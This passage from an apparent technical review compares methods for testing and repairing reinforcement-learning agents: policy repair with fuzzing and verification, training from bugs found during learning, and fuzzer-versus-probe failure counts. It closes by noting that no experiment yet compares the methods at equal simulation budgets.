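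Cascioli and colleagues tested the repaired policies from up to 10,000 starting states, which in most tasks they had not used for debugging. A start counts as unsafe if any run from it can end in failure. Where they couldn't check every possible run, they sampled 100. The results for seven of the 21 reported cases show the range:

| Task | Unsafe starts, before → after | Runs that reach the goal, before → after | Proved safe |
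|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga, aircraft logistics (5 jigs) | 100% → 0% | 69.4% → 100% | Yes |
| Truck on a short icy road, one way, parking allowed | 99.6% → 0% | 91.6% → 91.6% | Yes |
| Truck on a short icy road, both ways | 100% → 0% | 17.2% → 13.8% | Yes |
| Truck on a long road, one way | 100% → 1.2% | 0% → 98.8% | No |
| Follow Car | 22.4% → 0% | 77.6% → 100% | No |
| Stacking eight blocks (harder version) | 1.3% → 0% | 91.8% → 37.3% | No |
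| Transport | 2.3% → 0% | 0% → 0% | No |

The share of unsafe starts fell in 18 of the 21 cases. In two others, the loop ran out of time or memory before producing a final policy. In the remaining case, no safe policy exists. Verification succeeded in six cases and usually ran out of time or memory in the rest.

Repair sometimes made a policy safe but useless. With the blocks, the repaired policy started going round in circles. The Transport policy never reached its goal before or after the repair. Fault analysis doesn't detect such problems, because it counts an endless harmless loop as safe.

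Cascioli and colleagues also tried a simpler repair that blocks each faulty action only in the exact state where the analysis had found it. For the truck on the long road, blocking 11,349 faults this way lowered the share of unsafe starts from 100 to only 95.3 per cent, while changing the leaves lowered it to 1.2 per cent. In Follow Car, the simpler repair had no measurable effect. A list of faults is therefore of little use for repair unless the corrections also apply to similar states. Changing a leaf achieves this automatically because it affects every state that falls into that leaf.

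Leaving out verification changed the final share of unsafe starts in only one of the cases that finished, the truck that drives both ways on ice. Fuzzing alone left 29.3 per cent of that truck's starts unsafe. When verification was included, it found an unsafe run that led to further repairs, and the share fell to zero.

The main limitation for deep reinforcement learning is that the loop repairs an imitation of the agent and leaves the agent's neural network unchanged. Almost any weight in a neural network can affect the action in almost any state, so a small correction for one state may change the agent's behaviour in others. Verification and the existing fault analysis also need a formal description of the task.

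### Testing while the agent is still learning

In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) test neural-network agents repeatedly during training and use the bugs they find as additional starting states, so that the agents practise where they perform badly.

Before training, a fuzzer produces 500 or 1,000 pairs of states in which one is an easier version of the other. At 50 regular intervals during training, the program runs the current policy several times from both states of each pair. If every run from the easier state earns less than the matching run from the harder one, the easier state counts as a bug. With five runs from each state, two equally difficult states would still meet this condition by chance about one time in 32.

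The bugs go into a collection, and one that turns up in several rounds has a greater chance of selection. Each new training episode starts from the collection with probability

p = α(1 − Δ)

and from an ordinary start otherwise. Here Δ is the average change in return from one recent episode to the next, as a fraction of the highest recent return, and α is usually 0.5. When returns are steady, nearly half of the episodes start from bugs. When they fluctuate, the share falls, so that the agent doesn't forget how to handle ordinary starts. Repeated testing is necessary because a state that the agent handled well may become a bug as the policy changes.

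The researchers compared training with bugs to ordinary training in six tasks, with five training runs each. They compared bug counts only between policies with similar returns, because a stronger policy would probably have fewer bugs anyway. The number of bugs clearly fell in Lunar Lander and Highway, a driving task. It fell slightly in two navigation tasks, Go To Object and Dynamic Obstacle. The results were mixed in Bipedal Walker and in a road-junction crossing task, where policies in one range of returns had more bugs than with ordinary training. Training with bugs also produced high-return policies somewhat less often, although the best policies were about as good.

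The extra practice and the bug counts used the same pool of states, so the reduction in bugs may be smaller outside it. The count can also fall because a policy gets worse at the harder state of a pair, which makes it no longer look inconsistent even if it is no better at the easier one. Comparing policies with similar returns reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### No comparison with equal budgets

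No one appears to have published an experiment that runs state search and decision probing on the same agents with the same amount of simulation. In the closest study, Mehta and colleagues compared AIProbe with MDPFuzz and CureFuzz in five environments. In Bipedal Walker, AIProbe found about 7,900 distinct failures, CureFuzz 658 and MDPFuzz 126, but in Lava, CureFuzz found about 214,000 and AIProbe about 6,800.

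These numbers mainly compare ways of choosing configurations. AIProbe spreads 10,000 tasks evenly over the range of every setting, and its total includes failures on tasks that its planner had already judged impossible. In Lava, all its failures were of this kind. Mehta and colleagues did not run the planner on the fuzzers' failures, so nobody knows how many of the 214,000 were the agent's fault.

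Each fuzzer had a budget of 12 hours per run, while AIProbe's planner could take up to an hour and a half on a single task, so eight difficult tasks could last as long as an entire fuzzing run.

Studies of the combined methods lack the comparisons needed to show how much of the improvement comes from identifying faults. Cascioli and colleagues compared their loop with and without verification, and with two kinds of repair, but not with a version that trains on failed runs without locating the faults. Eniser, Lin and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training, but not with training from other unusual states that had not been confirmed as bugs, so some of the improvement may come from more varied starts. In Pranger and colleagues' gridworld, an agent trained from starts all over the grid was safe wherever safety was possible, which also suggests that varied starts help.

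We therefore cannot say which approach finds more avoidable failures per hour of simulation, or whether a developer with a fixed amount of simulation time should use it to find more failures or to analyse those already found. A fair experiment would give both approaches the same number of simulator steps, including those used to train rivals and surrogates. It would then repair one copy of the agent with each set of findings and compare the copies from new starting states. The repair may take longer than the tests. Kang and colleagues limited their repair experiment to Bipedal Walker partly because training for CARLA would have taken more than a month.
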